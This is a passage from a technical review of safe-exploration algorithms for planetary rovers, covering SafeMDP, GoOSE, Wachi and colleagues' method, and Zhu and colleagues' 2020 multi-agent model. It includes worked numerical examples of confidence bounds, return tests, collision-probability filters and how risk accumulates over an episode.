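for at least one uncertified cell $s'$, where $u_t$ is the upper confidence bound. Say the upper bounds are 2.8 at cell 0 and 3.4 at cell 1. Cell 3 is 3 m from cell 0, and $2.8-3$ is negative, so nothing the rover could plausibly read at cell 0 would certify cell 3. From cell 1 the distance is 2 m and the result is 1.4, so cell 1 is an expander. If a reading there raises its lower bound to 2.2, then cell 3 has a value of at least 0.2 and gets its certificate.

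When there are several expanders, SafeMDP picks the one with the widest gap between its bounds, because a reading there is the most informative. It computes the shortest path to that cell through certified cells, and the rover drives there, takes a reading and updates the GP. This repeats until no expanders are left or the gap at each one is at most $\varepsilon$, the accuracy the user asked for. SafeMDP ignores distance when it picks an expander, so the rover may drive all the way across the known area for a single reading.

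### What the theorem promises

Whether exploration is complete depends on what an ideal rover could achieve. This rover starts from the safe seed $S_0$ and knows the safety value of every accepted cell to within $\varepsilon$. It adds all the cells that it can then certify, reach and return from, and repeats this until the set stops growing. Turchetta and colleagues write $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ for the final set and $\bar R_0(S_0)$ for the set that a rover with perfect measurements would get.

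Their theorem assumes a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the kernel norm, bounded noise and a safe seed whose cells the rover can travel between. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the rover visits is safe, and after a finite number of measurements the accepted set contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$. Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel used it for the chance of getting home.

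Exploration can be complete in the theorem's sense even if the rover never reaches most of the safe cells. On a flat plain where every cell has a safety value of 0.9, all cells are safe. But if the cells are 1 m apart and $L=1$, the rover can infer that a neighbouring cell is safe only if the value of its current cell is at least 1. It would therefore never leave its starting cell, and its exploration would still count as complete. Halving the spacing would let it move, since $0.9-0.5$ is positive.

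The proof also requires very cautious confidence bounds. They lie $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations from the mean, where

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta).$$

The constant $B$ bounds the squared kernel norm, and $\gamma_t$ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the information capacity, the most that $t$ noisy measurements can reveal about the function. A function that may change quickly from cell to cell has a larger information capacity and takes more measurements to learn. With $B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and an information capacity of 10 after ten measurements, $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ is about 668. Even if the rover's best estimate of a cell's value had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the lower bound would be about 67 units below that estimate.

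The number of measurements is at most the smallest $t^*$ for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ge\frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad C=\frac{8}{\log(1+\eta^{-2})},$$

with $\eta$ the standard deviation of the noise. For 1,000 cells and $\eta=\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to more than 200 trillion measurements, even if the information capacity stays at 10. The bound proves that the exploration will end, but it is useless for estimating when.

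### The test on Mars terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a real elevation map of a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, divided into 1 m cells. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 as a precaution. Safety depended on the move rather than the cell, because a slope too steep to climb may be safe to descend, so they added an extra state for every move. The rover started on a plain. One corner of the map had a hill it could not climb, and another had a crater it could not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

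SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The alternatives each lacked some part of it:

- A version without expanders measured wherever it was most uncertain. It was safe, but it covered only a small part of the area, since many of its readings did nothing to enlarge the safe set.
- A version that ignored returnability soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target.
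- A version that ignored the slope limit treated every cell as reachable. It drove over the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Random exploration also attempted an unsafe move after a while.

These failures make a good case for combining the slope limit with returnability, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the tested program differed from the one in the proof. It fixed $\beta$ at 2, far below the value the formula requires. It also certified moves directly from the GP's confidence bounds and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. This avoids the problem on the flat plain, since a GP that has seen several similar readings becomes confident about the next cell. But it relies on the GP correctly modelling how smooth the terrain is, and Turchetta and colleagues write that they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and satisfactory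 exploration. On an unknown planet, someone would have to choose the right settings before the rover moves.

### Exploring for a reward

A rover usually has a purpose beyond mapping safe ground. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) treats reward and safety as two unknown functions and models each with its own GP. The model can therefore represent valuable crater floors that are deadly and safe plains that offer little reward. The moves are again deterministic and known.

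Their algorithm uses SafeMDP's definition of a safe state and also defines unsafe states. For example, if a cell's upper bound is 1.5 below the threshold and $L=1$, every cell within 1.5 m of it is unsafe. Cells that are certified but not returnable are also unsafe. All remaining cells are uncertain.

At every step the algorithm solves two MDPs. The pessimistic one forbids uncertain cells, and the optimistic one allows them. Let $\bar J$ and $\hat J$ be the values that these two plans assign to a state. The rover moves to the safe state with the highest

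$$\bar J+w\,(\hat J-\bar J),$$

where the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is what the rover might gain if the uncertain cells turned out to be safe. Suppose cell A has a value of 10 under both plans, while cell B is worth 8 under the pessimistic plan and 16 under the optimistic one. With $w=0.5$, B scores 12 and the rover goes there, towards ground that might pay off. With $w=0.2$, B scores 9.6 and the rover prefers A. In either case it enters only cells that it already knows to be safe.

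In 100 random worlds of 30 by 30 cells, the algorithm collected 77% of the reward available to an agent that knew both functions. The corresponding figures were 74% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 70% for SafeMDP. Results varied so much from world to world that the lead of three percentage points could well be chance. The two tests on Martian terrain, one run each, show larger differences:

| Method | Reward, 40 × 30 m area | Reward, area near Holden Crater |
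|---|---|---|
| Wachi and colleagues | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known, reward unknown | 48 | 78 |
| Both known | 63 | 458 |

SafeMDP scores low because it doesn't look for rewards. In the last column, most of the loss came from not knowing where the reward was, and little came from caution. Knowing the safety function in advance would have raised the score only from 67 to 78, while knowing the reward as well would have raised it to 458. The region of scientific interest was some distance away, and until the rover came across it, all directions looked equally good, so it chose among them at random.

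Wachi and colleagues prove that, except during a limited number of steps, the blended value the algorithm computes is close to the corresponding blend of the best optimistic and the best pessimistic value. This guarantee about the reward is modest, because it doesn't bound how far the rover falls short of the best safe policy. They also set aside hazards that are simply present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs, because a smooth function describes these poorly.

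### Exploring only where the goal requires it

SafeMDP is guaranteed to find a safe route to a goal if its measurements can establish one, but it also maps everything else. Wachi and colleagues' rover concentrates on promising ground but may never find the route. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an algorithm that directs its exploration at a goal and keeps SafeMDP's guarantee.

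GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary algorithm that has no notion of safety, which they call the oracle. The oracle proposes a place to go, and GoOSE finds out whether the rover can go there safely. To do this it maintains two sets. With the threshold at 0, a cell $x$ qualifies for the pessimistic safe set if some cell $z$ already in the set satisfies

$$l_t(z)-L\,d(x,z)\ge 0,$$

and for the optimistic safe set if some $z$ satisfies

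$$u_t(z)-L\,d(x,z)-\varepsilon\ge 0.$$

Both sets also require a route to each cell and back. The rover may enter only cells in the pessimistic set. The oracle must choose its proposals from the optimistic set, which contains the cells that further measurements might show to be safe.

GoOSE keeps expanding both sets until they stop growing, before it takes the next reading. In the line of cells, it would therefore accept cell 2 in round 1 if there were no drop. For a chain of $m$ cells in which each cell can be used to certify the next as safe, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds and GoOSE needs one.

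Suppose the oracle proposes cell 5 on that line. Cell 5 is in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic set, which contains cells 0 to 2, so GoOSE has to learn more. It ranks the cells of unknown safety, for example by how short a route to the goal through them would be. It then finds the highest-ranked cells that a measurement could immediately certify as safe, and sends the rover to the most uncertain safe cell where such a measurement is possible. The rover therefore measures at the eastern edge of the known ground rather than the western edge.

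If the readings lower the upper bounds at cells 0, 1 and 2 to 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8, then no measurement at these cells can ever show that cell 3 is safe. GoOSE removes cell 3 and everything behind it from the optimistic set, and the oracle has to propose another goal. Cell 3 may still be safe, but the rover cannot establish this from the cells it is allowed to visit.

The oracle can be a route planner or a standard optimisation rule that proposes the point with the highest upper confidence bound. On random test functions, the version with the optimisation rule found good settings faster than SafeOpt, which measures points on the boundary of the safe region even when the best point lies well inside it. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) also evaluates this version.

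The theorem for GoOSE has the same form as SafeMDP's. The rover is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the number of safety measurements has a finite upper limit. This holds for any ranking of the cells, because GoOSE stops measuring a cell once its bounds are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, which takes a limited number of readings. Once every cell in the set has reached this precision, either the set has grown or there are no more cells to add. If the ranking treats all cells alike, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does.

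The required confidence bounds are far less extreme, because Turchetta and colleagues could use a newer result about GPs. The multiplier is now

$$B+4\eta\sqrt{\gamma_t+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ bounds the norm itself. With the numbers used for SafeMDP, it falls from 668 to 2.5, and the limit on measurements from over 200 trillion to about 11 million. A multiplier of 2.5 is close to what people use in practice. The catch is that the calculation takes a norm of at most 1 for granted.

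For the experiments, they set $\beta$ to 3 and again relied on the GP's bounds directly, since the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate. The rover had to find a safe path to a given goal on maps of 16 places on Mars. The maps had sides of 100 to 150 cells, and each cell was 10 m wide. Before each run, they fitted the GP's settings to 1,000 noisy measurements from the map. On a real mission, these measurements could come from satellite images. The table shows averages over 64 start and goal pairs, as a percentage of SafeMDP's figures.

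| Measure | GoOSE | Wachi and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path to the goal | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration drive | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements and much less computing time, but its rover incurred about 18 times the driving cost of Wachi and colleagues' rover. Which is better depends on whether driving or computing is scarcer, and on how much it matters that only GoOSE is guaranteed to find a path that its measurements can certify. GoOSE's driving cost may be easy to reduce. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving lower priority to cells further from the rover, which preserves the guarantee because it holds for any ranking of cells.

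## 2020: a model with factorised transitions, one unknown reward and two kinds of safety

SafeMDP and GoOSE guide one rover over unknown ground, while the team planners guide several rovers over known ground. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues combined the two problems in a model they call an MDP-MA, a Markov decision process with multiple agents. It takes factorised transitions from the team planners, and the GP and the safe seed from SafeMDP. Each rover chooses its own moves after running a set of tests on them, with no planning for the team as a whole.

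### The model

An MDP-MA consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the dynamics $f$ and the reward function $r$. The states are continuous, so a rover can be at any point of the map, but it chooses from a discrete list of moves. All $N$ agents move at the same moment, and their transitions factorise:

$$f(\mathbf{s}_{t+1}|\mathbf{s}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}f(s^i_{t+1}|s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

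Every factor uses the same transition function $f$, so two rovers in an MDP-MA that make the same move from the same spot have the same probability of reaching each location. The definition that Dibangoye and colleagues use gives each agent its own transition function. Zhu and colleagues note that the list of moves may differ between agents, so a modeller can still describe a slow rover by giving it shorter moves.

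Melo and Veloso (2011), in *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions*, apply independence more selectively. In their example, three robots drive to their goals, and two need the same narrow doorway. Those two share information and coordinate near the doorway, and all three act independently everywhere else. An MDP-MA keeps the robots' movements independent even in the doorway and treats a meeting there only as a forbidden state. It also omits a part of the state that Melo and Veloso include, which belongs to no robot and could record, for example, whether a dust storm is blowing.

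In a multi-agent MDP as Melo and Veloso define it, all agents receive the same reward, which makes the task fully cooperative. In an MDP-MA, each agent receives only the reward of its own position, so a rover gains nothing from another's success. It loses nothing either, because visiting a place does not use up the reward there. A rover may also pursue a goal other than reward, such as visiting as many new states as possible.

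| Item | What a rover knows about it |
|---|---|
| Dynamics $f$, threshold $h$, jointly unsafe set $U$ | everything, from the start |
| Starting positions | everything; they lie outside $U$ |
| All rovers' positions and moves | everything, at every step |
| Reward function $r$ | noisy readings at its own positions only |
| Other rovers' readings | nothing |
| Other rovers' policies | nothing at the start |

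After 50 steps, three rovers have taken 150 readings in total, but each has to build its map from its own 50. A rover may watch another cross a plain unharmed and still have to stay off that plain because it has taken no readings nearby itself.

Zhu and colleagues describe the problem as a relaxed Dec-POMDP, since the agents see everything and move independently. But it is harder than a Dec-POMDP in one respect, because the agents have not agreed on their policies in advance, as a planned team can, and may not even be running the same algorithm.

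### Safe alone, unsafe together

Besides the threshold $h$ for individual safety, the model has the jointly unsafe set $U$, which contains combinations of all $N$ states. If rovers collide when they come within a distance $m$ of each other, then

$$U=\{(s^1,\dots,s^N):\ d(s^i,s^j)\le m\ \text{ for some } i\ne j\}.$$

$U$ can also forbid agents from being too far apart. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, two quadcopters carry an item together and lose it if they separate.

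*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes problems in which the agent must avoid a set of unsafe states from problems in which it must satisfy a constraint at every time step, as in planetary exploration. The MDP-MA combines the two. The rovers know the unsafe set $U$ exactly, but they have to discover where the constraint $r\ge h$ holds.

$U$ cannot be replaced by a separate list of permitted places for each rover. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are individually safe places that are far apart. It is safe for rover 1 to be at $x$ and rover 2 at $y$, or the reverse, so both lists would have to include both places. The lists would then also permit both rovers to be at $x$, where they would collide.

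*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result about programs. It constructs two numbered families of agents, in which every agent is safe on every input when it runs alone. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. So no list of approved agents can be drawn up such that a pair is safe exactly when both agents are on it.

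Some lists are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, if rover 1 keeps to the western half of the map and rover 2 to the eastern half, with a gap between them, they never collide. But this rules out many harmless combinations of positions, and somebody has to assign the halves beforehand.

Staying outside $U$ at the present step isn't enough either, because $U$ contains the collisions but not the positions from which a collision has become unavoidable. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) gives an example with three agents. Any two of them could avoid each other from where they are, yet the three still come too close, although all try to keep clear. A rover with neighbours closing in from the left and right is in this situation, since it can dodge one only by driving towards the other. $U$ also includes a crash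 between rovers 2 and 3, which rover 1 cannot prevent.

### Where the known dynamics stop being true

The product formula describes the rovers only until they enter $U$, because after a crash $f$ no longer correctly predicts where the damaged rovers will go. The 2020 method allows some risk of this, since it requires only that the estimated probability of avoiding $U$ be high enough.

Because $U$ refers to positions at whole time steps, it can also miss a crash. If rover 1 drives from $x$ to $y$ while rover 2 drives from $y$ to $x$, they are apart before and after the move but collide head-on in between. Turchetta and colleagues' trick of adding an extra state for every move would solve this, since $U$ could then include the pair of half-completed moves.

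Hollows cause a similar difficulty. The rovers know $f$ but not where the hollows are, so $f$ cannot show that a hollow traps whatever drives into it. If it did, a rover could find the hollows by reading $f$. Any calculation based on $f$ therefore treats driving out of a hollow as no harder than driving across a plain. This matters when a rover works out whether it can get back.

### One function for value and danger

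A state is safe exactly when its reward is at least $h$, so every unsafe state has a lower reward than every safe one. The model therefore cannot represent a crater floor that is both valuable and deadly.

Subtracting a penalty for danger from the reward handles such places only if the penalty is large enough. With a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 12, a deadly crater with rock worth 10 gets a reward of −2 and is correctly classed as unsafe, but one with rock worth 15 gets 3 and counts as safe. A penalty of 20 would handle both, but $r$ would drop steeply at each rim. Steeper drops give a function a larger Lipschitz constant and, in general, a larger kernel norm, so the rover would need wider safety margins everywhere, including on the plain.

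Zhu and colleagues suggest that their setting also suits autonomous cars, each of which tries to go fast without colliding. The definition of individual safety fits this example badly, because if the reward is speed, then $r(s)\ge h$ sets a minimum speed and the fastest car counts as the safest.

A partial solution, which the definition allows, is to have $U$ contain every joint state in which a particular rover is on the crater floor, wherever the others are. The model can then represent a valuable and deadly place that is known in advance, but not one that the rovers have yet to discover, which is the case safe exploration is meant for.

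A separate safety function removes the restriction, as in the single-agent model that Wachi and colleagues published in 2018. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also keep safety separate from reward, but their algorithm has two stages. It first expands the region it can certify as safe, then collects reward inside that region. They prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stays safe and reaches a near-optimal policy.

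Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, make the same separation for several agents. Their drones monitor gorilla nests and must keep out of zones of extreme weather, but don't know the density of nests or the location of these zones. A model with one function for both could not describe a storm over a place with many nests.

Separation also adds work, because the agent has to measure two quantities and someone has to choose two kernels and justify two bounds on the norm. A rover with a single function needs only one map, which also helps it guess where the others want to go, since their rewards come from the same function. However, rovers that all seek the highest ground will tend to converge on the same peak, which is the safest place on the map for each rover individually but also the most likely place for a collision.

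Zhu and colleagues call the shared reward function a strong assumption and acknowledge that some collaborative tasks violate it. Their example of two competing football teams also violates it if a state is just a position, because the teams want the ball at opposite ends of the pitch. Including each player's team in the state would fix this, but a player's readings would then help predict the other team's rewards only to the extent that the kernel treats the two teams as similar.

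### How a rover checks a move

SafeMDP could certify individual states because every move led to exactly one of them. A rover whose wheels slip chooses an action and may end up in any of several states, so Zhu and colleagues test combinations of a state and an action. Let $r_t^l(s')$ be the lower confidence bound on the reward at a possible next state $s'$. Averaging these bounds, weighted by how likely each next state is, gives the expected lower bound of the action:

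$$lr_t(s,a)=\int_{\mathcal{S}} f(s'|s,a)\,r_t^l(s')\,ds'.$$

The action passes if $lr_t(s,a)\ge h$.

The rover also has to be able to get back. Starting from the safe seed $S_0$, it builds up a set of returnable states:

$$S_j=S_{j-1}\cup\left\{s:\ \exists a\ \text{ with }\int_{S_{j-1}}f(s'|s,a)\,ds'\ge\tau\ \text{ and }\ lr_t(s,a)\ge h\right\}.$$

A state joins the set if the rover has some action there that leads into the existing set with probability at least $\tau$ and has an acceptable expected lower bound. The rover repeats this until the set stops growing, which gives $\bar S_t$. It then calculates the chance that the action it is considering leads into that set:

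$$return_t(s,a)=\int_{\bar S_t}f(s'|s,a)\,ds'.$$

The action passes if this is at least $\tau$.

The quantity $return_t$ is the probability of landing in a state that counts as returnable, but the journey home from there may also fail. Suppose $\tau=0.95$ and an action leads into states nine moves from the seed. The rover lands in the returnable set with a probability of at least 0.95, and each of the nine moves back succeeds with a probability of at least 0.95. The definition therefore guarantees only a $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ chance of getting home this way. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level, by contrast, applied to the whole journey.

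Random transitions account for part of the difference from Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, but not for all of it:

| | SafeMDP | Filter for the MDP-MA |
|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | states | actions in a given state |
| Safety of the next state | its own certificate | average over all possible next states |
| Way back | only through certified states | through states that have an acceptable action |
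| Lipschitz constant | extends certificates to nearby states | assumed, but not used in the tests |
| Accepted set over time | never shrinks | rebuilt from the seed at every step |

The last row means that a disappointing reading can remove states from $\bar S_t$, possibly including the one where the rover is standing.

### A 10% risk that passes both tests

Averaging the lower bounds lets good outcomes compensate for bad ones. Suppose $h=0$ and a rover in the safe seed considers driving along a ledge. With probability 0.9 it reaches the far end, where the lower bound is 2. With probability 0.1 it slides into a hollow, where the lower bound is −5. Under $f$, it can drive back with certainty from either place to its starting place, where the lower bound is 1.

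| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lower bound of the action | $0.9\times2+0.1\times(-5)=1.3$ | at least 0, so it passes |
| Is the hollow returnable? | way back: probability 1, expected lower bound 1 | yes |
| Is the far end returnable? | way back: probability 1, expected lower bound 1 | yes |
| Return probability of the action | $0.9+0.1=1$ | passes, even for $\tau=1$ |

The rover may therefore take an action with a 10% chance of leading to a state that nobody has certified as safe. The return test doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't check whether a returnable state is itself safe. The hollow counts as returnable because of where the rover can go from there. Since $f$ cannot take traps into account, the hollow looks easy to leave even if no rover could return from it. SafeMDP's condition would have excluded the hollow, because it allows a route back only through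 certified states.

With these two lower bounds, the action passes as long as the chance of sliding is at most $2/7$, or about 29%. If the lower bound at the far end were 20, the action would pass with an 80% chance of sliding. Even at a 10% risk per move, ten such moves carry a 65% chance of at least one slide.

A state without a certificate may still be safe. With $\beta=2$, the tests give the same result whether the hollow's lower bound of −5 comes from a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 or from a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first case, the GP gives the hollow a 37% chance of being unsafe, so the risk of the move is 3.7%. In the second, the hollow is almost certainly unsafe and the risk is the full 10%.

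Other research on safe learning has found the same weakness in averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that can repeat an action for one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time. If its damage must never exceed 5, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. If the limit applies only to expected damage, an optimal policy repeats the action with probability $5/6$ each time, which does no damage in a sixth of the episodes and at least 10 units in 16% of them.

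A constraint on probability avoids this. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint that requires the agent to stay in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. It adds that a suitably chosen limit on expected cost can imply this constraint, though the two are not equivalent. For example, if each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the expected total cost is at most 0.05, then the agent's chance of ever taking an unsafe step is at most 5%. The expected lower bound doesn't limit this chance, because it averages rewards instead of counting unsafe steps.

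Two changes would fix the filter, at least for the ledge. One is to include a state in the returnable set only if its own lower bound is at least $h$. That would exclude the hollow and lower the return probability to 0.9, so the filter would block the move for any $\tau$ above 0.9.

The other change uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ already in the model. If a rover's possible next positions are at most a distance $D$ apart, their true rewards differ by at most $LD$. Requiring $lr_t(s,a)\ge h+LD$ would therefore make every possible next state safe, provided that the confidence bounds hold. With $L=1$ and $D=0.6$, the margin is 0.6. The original test thus does little harm where slips are short and slopes are gentle, but it is unreliable at the edge of a cliff, where a short slip changes the reward a lot.

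### When no action passes

In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues set $\tau=1$, the strictest possible value, which is incompatible with how their rovers move. They model slips as Gaussian errors, which have a nonzero chance of carrying a rover anywhere on the map. Under this model, no action leads into $\bar S_t$ with probability 1 unless $\bar S_t$ covers practically the whole map. Their pseudocode also requires a return probability strictly greater than $\tau$, which is impossible for $\tau=1$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses constraints that must hold with probability 1, for which unbounded noise causes the same problem.

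The program used in the experiments must therefore have approximated these probabilities, departed from the pseudocode, or relied on the rule for when no action passes all the tests. Under that rule, the rover takes the action with the lowest estimated risk of entering $U$, regardless of its expected lower bound and its return probability. The rover may therefore drive into a hollow to avoid a collision, and the accuracy of its collision estimate depends on how well it can predict the other rovers' moves.

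## 2020: predicting the other agents to avoid joint danger

In the 2020 model, each rover knows the dynamics $f$ and sees where all the others are. Because the rovers all choose their moves at the same time, each has to predict the others' moves to estimate the risk of a collision.

In the 2020 method, a rover uses its own map to work out where the others probably want to go. It could avoid predicting by keeping out of every place that another rover might reach, but this would be very restrictive. In the Mars simulation that Zhu and colleagues ran, 19 other rovers drive around a 10 m by 10 m area in steps of 1 m. If the area is divided into 100 cells and the rovers are scattered at random, about 54% of the cells are within one move of another rover, so over half the map would be off limits at any time. Assuming that the others move at random is less restrictive, but then a rover heading for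 a nearby peak is considered just as likely to turn back as to carry on.

### What a move is worth to another rover

All rovers have the same dynamics and reward function, so a move from a given position has the same true value for each of them. This lets a rover estimate what a move is worth to another rover by calculating Q-values at the other's position. The true reward is unknown, so the rover uses its GP's mean reward to calculate a mean value $Q^\mu$, and the upper and lower confidence bounds on the reward to calculate an upper value $Q^u$ and a lower value $Q^l$. Neural networks approximate all three functions because the states are continuous. Training repeatedly samples a next state from $f$ and adjusts the network's output towards the estimated reward there plus the value of the best move from that state.

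Small uncertainties about the reward add up to larger ones about Q-values. If every reward is known to within 0.03 and the discount factor is 0.9, the Q-values are known only to within $0.03/(1-0.9)=0.3$.

### Two policies and three unknown numbers

Even a rover that knows what each move is worth to another can't be sure which one the other will choose. Zhu and colleagues assume that every other agent mixes two common exploration strategies. With probability $\epsilon$ it follows an optimistic policy, which favours moves that might turn out well, and otherwise it follows a Boltzmann policy, which favours moves with a high expected value:

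$$\pi_o(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q^u(s,a)/T_o}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^u(s,a')/T_o}},\qquad
\pi_b(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q^\mu(s,a)/T_b}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q^\mu(s,a')/T_b}}.$$

The temperatures $T_o$ and $T_b$ determine how consistently the agent picks the better move. Suppose another rover can go right, with a mean Q-value of 1.0, or left, with 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5, the Boltzmann policy makes it 3.3 times as likely to go right as left. At a temperature of 5, the two moves are almost equally likely.

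Zhu and colleagues call the assumption mild because many policies fit this description. For example, an $\epsilon$-greedy agent usually takes the best move but picks one at random with probability $\epsilon$. The mixture reproduces this behaviour as $T_o$ goes to infinity and $T_b$ goes to zero.

The rover doesn't know $\epsilon$ or the temperatures, so it estimates them separately for each of the others. It chooses the values that make the observed moves most likely, which means maximising

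$$\sum_k\log\Big(\epsilon\,\pi_o(s_k,a_k)+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_b(s_k,a_k)\Big)$$

over all past steps $k$. If another rover follows only the Boltzmann policy and has gone left twice in ten such choices, the best estimate of its temperature is 0.43. If it has gone left four times, the estimate is 1.5.

This method's predictions can be badly overconfident after only a few observations. If the other rover has faced one such choice and gone right, a temperature close to zero fits best, and the predicted probability that it will go left next time is close to zero.

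Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, avoid this by assigning a probability to each of about ten values of $\beta=1/T$. Their quadcopter flies around a walking person, predicts the person's movements with a Boltzmann policy, and updates these probabilities after every movement.

In a simplified version with two temperatures, 0.1 and 5, that are equally likely at first, the predicted probability of a move to the left is still 16% after one move to the right. After ten moves to the right it is 0.3%, and a single move to the left then raises it to 12%.

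### An upper bound on each move

For safety, the rover should err on the side of overestimating the probability of a dangerous move. Zhu and colleagues do this by lowering the values of the alternatives:

$$\pi_o^{u}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q^u(s,a)/T_o}}{e^{Q^u(s,a)/T_o}+\sum_{a'\ne a}e^{Q^\mu(s,a')/T_o}},$$

$$\pi_b^{u}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q^\mu(s,a)/T_b}}{e^{Q^\mu(s,a)/T_b}+\sum_{a'\ne a}e^{Q^l(s,a')/T_b}}.$$

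Let the Q-values in the example be known to within 0.3, and let both temperatures be 0.5:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Q-value | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Lower and upper Q-value | 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
| Estimated probability | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Upper bound on the probability | 0.86 | 0.35 |

The uncertainty is the same for both moves, so the two policies give identical numbers and $\epsilon$ makes no difference.

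The upper bound of 0.35 doesn't cover every case the confidence bounds allow. Both true Q-values could be 0.7, and then the other rover would go left half the time. The formulas miss this case because each shifts the difference between the two Q-values by only 0.3, when it could be off by 0.6. They also treat the fitted temperatures as exact, so after the single move to the right, the upper bound for left falls almost to zero along with the estimate.

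The formulas give very wide bounds while the map is still poor. If the Q-values were known only to within 3, the upper bound for left would be 0.99. A rover near unfamiliar ground therefore assumes that the others could do almost anything, and it becomes less cautious as it takes more readings.

### The probability of avoiding $U$

The next step converts the upper bounds on moves into upper bounds on positions. For another agent $i$, these are

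$$g^i(s')=\sum_a\big(\epsilon\,\pi_o^u(s^i,a)+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_b^u(s^i,a)\big)\,f(s'|s^i,a).$$

For each of its own moves, agent 1 then estimates a lower bound on the probability of avoiding the jointly unsafe set $U$:

$$lc(s^1,a^1)=\int_{\mathcal S}\left(1-\int_{u\in U:\,u^1=s'}\prod_{i=2}^{N}g^i(u^i)\,du\right)f(s'|s^1,a^1)\,ds'.$$

The outer integral covers the places where agent 1 might end up. For each place, the inner integral adds up the probabilities of all the joint positions of the other agents that would be forbidden with agent 1 there. Each joint probability is the product of the individual agents' probabilities, because the agents choose their moves separately and their transitions factorise.

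A move passes if $lc$ is at least the joint-safety threshold $c$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.7. If a move by our rover causes a collision when the other rover goes left but is safe otherwise, its $lc$ is $1-0.35=0.65$, so the filter blocks it. With the point estimate in place of the upper bound, $lc$ would be 0.77 and the move would pass.

The formula becomes overly cautious when there are many agents. In the example, the upper bounds for left and right add up to 1.21, although the true probabilities must add up to 1. $U$ contains every collision between rovers 1 and 2, wherever the other rovers are, so the inner integral also runs over the other rovers' positions. Each additional rover with the same bounds multiplies the estimated risk by 1.21. Eighteen of them multiply it by more than 30, so a real risk of 1% would fail the test.

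A possible crash between rovers 2 and 3 also lowers $lc$ for every action rover 1 could take. Counting only collisions that involve rover 1, and adding the risk from each other rover separately, would avoid both problems.

### The complete rule

At each step, the rover goes through the following procedure:

1. It finds the moves that pass the individual filter, which tests the expected lower bound on the reward and the ability to return.
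2. It finds the moves for which $lc\ge c$.
3. If any moves pass both filters, it takes the one that best serves its objective, such as collecting reward or visiting the most uncertain place.
4. If none do, it takes the move with the highest $lc$, even if that move fails the individual filter.

It then moves, takes a reading, and updates its GP, its Q-values and its estimates of the other agents' policies.

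The last rule can give very poor results when a move only just fails. Suppose $h=0$ and $c=0.7$, and all four moves pass the return test:

| Move | Expected lower bound on reward | $lc$ |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| East | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| South | −5.0 | 0.95 |
| West | −1.0 | 0.80 |

No move passes both filters, so the rover goes south, where the ground looks worst. If $lc$ for north had been 0.70, the rover would have gone north. A fallback that first tried the individually safe move with the highest $lc$ would also have sent it north, with a collision risk 0.01 above the limit.

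The rover can only move up, down, left or right, so it can't wait for the others to pass. Zhu and colleagues also make a rover that leaves the map reappear on the opposite side, so that it can't avoid collisions by pushing against the edge to stay in place.

### What a threshold of 0.7 means over 50 steps

The threshold applies to each step separately, and the risks accumulate. In the Mars simulation, an episode lasts 50 steps. If every step sat exactly at $c=0.7$ and the risks were independent, the chance of getting through all 50 without entering $U$ would be

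$$0.7^{50}\approx 2\times10^{-8}.$$

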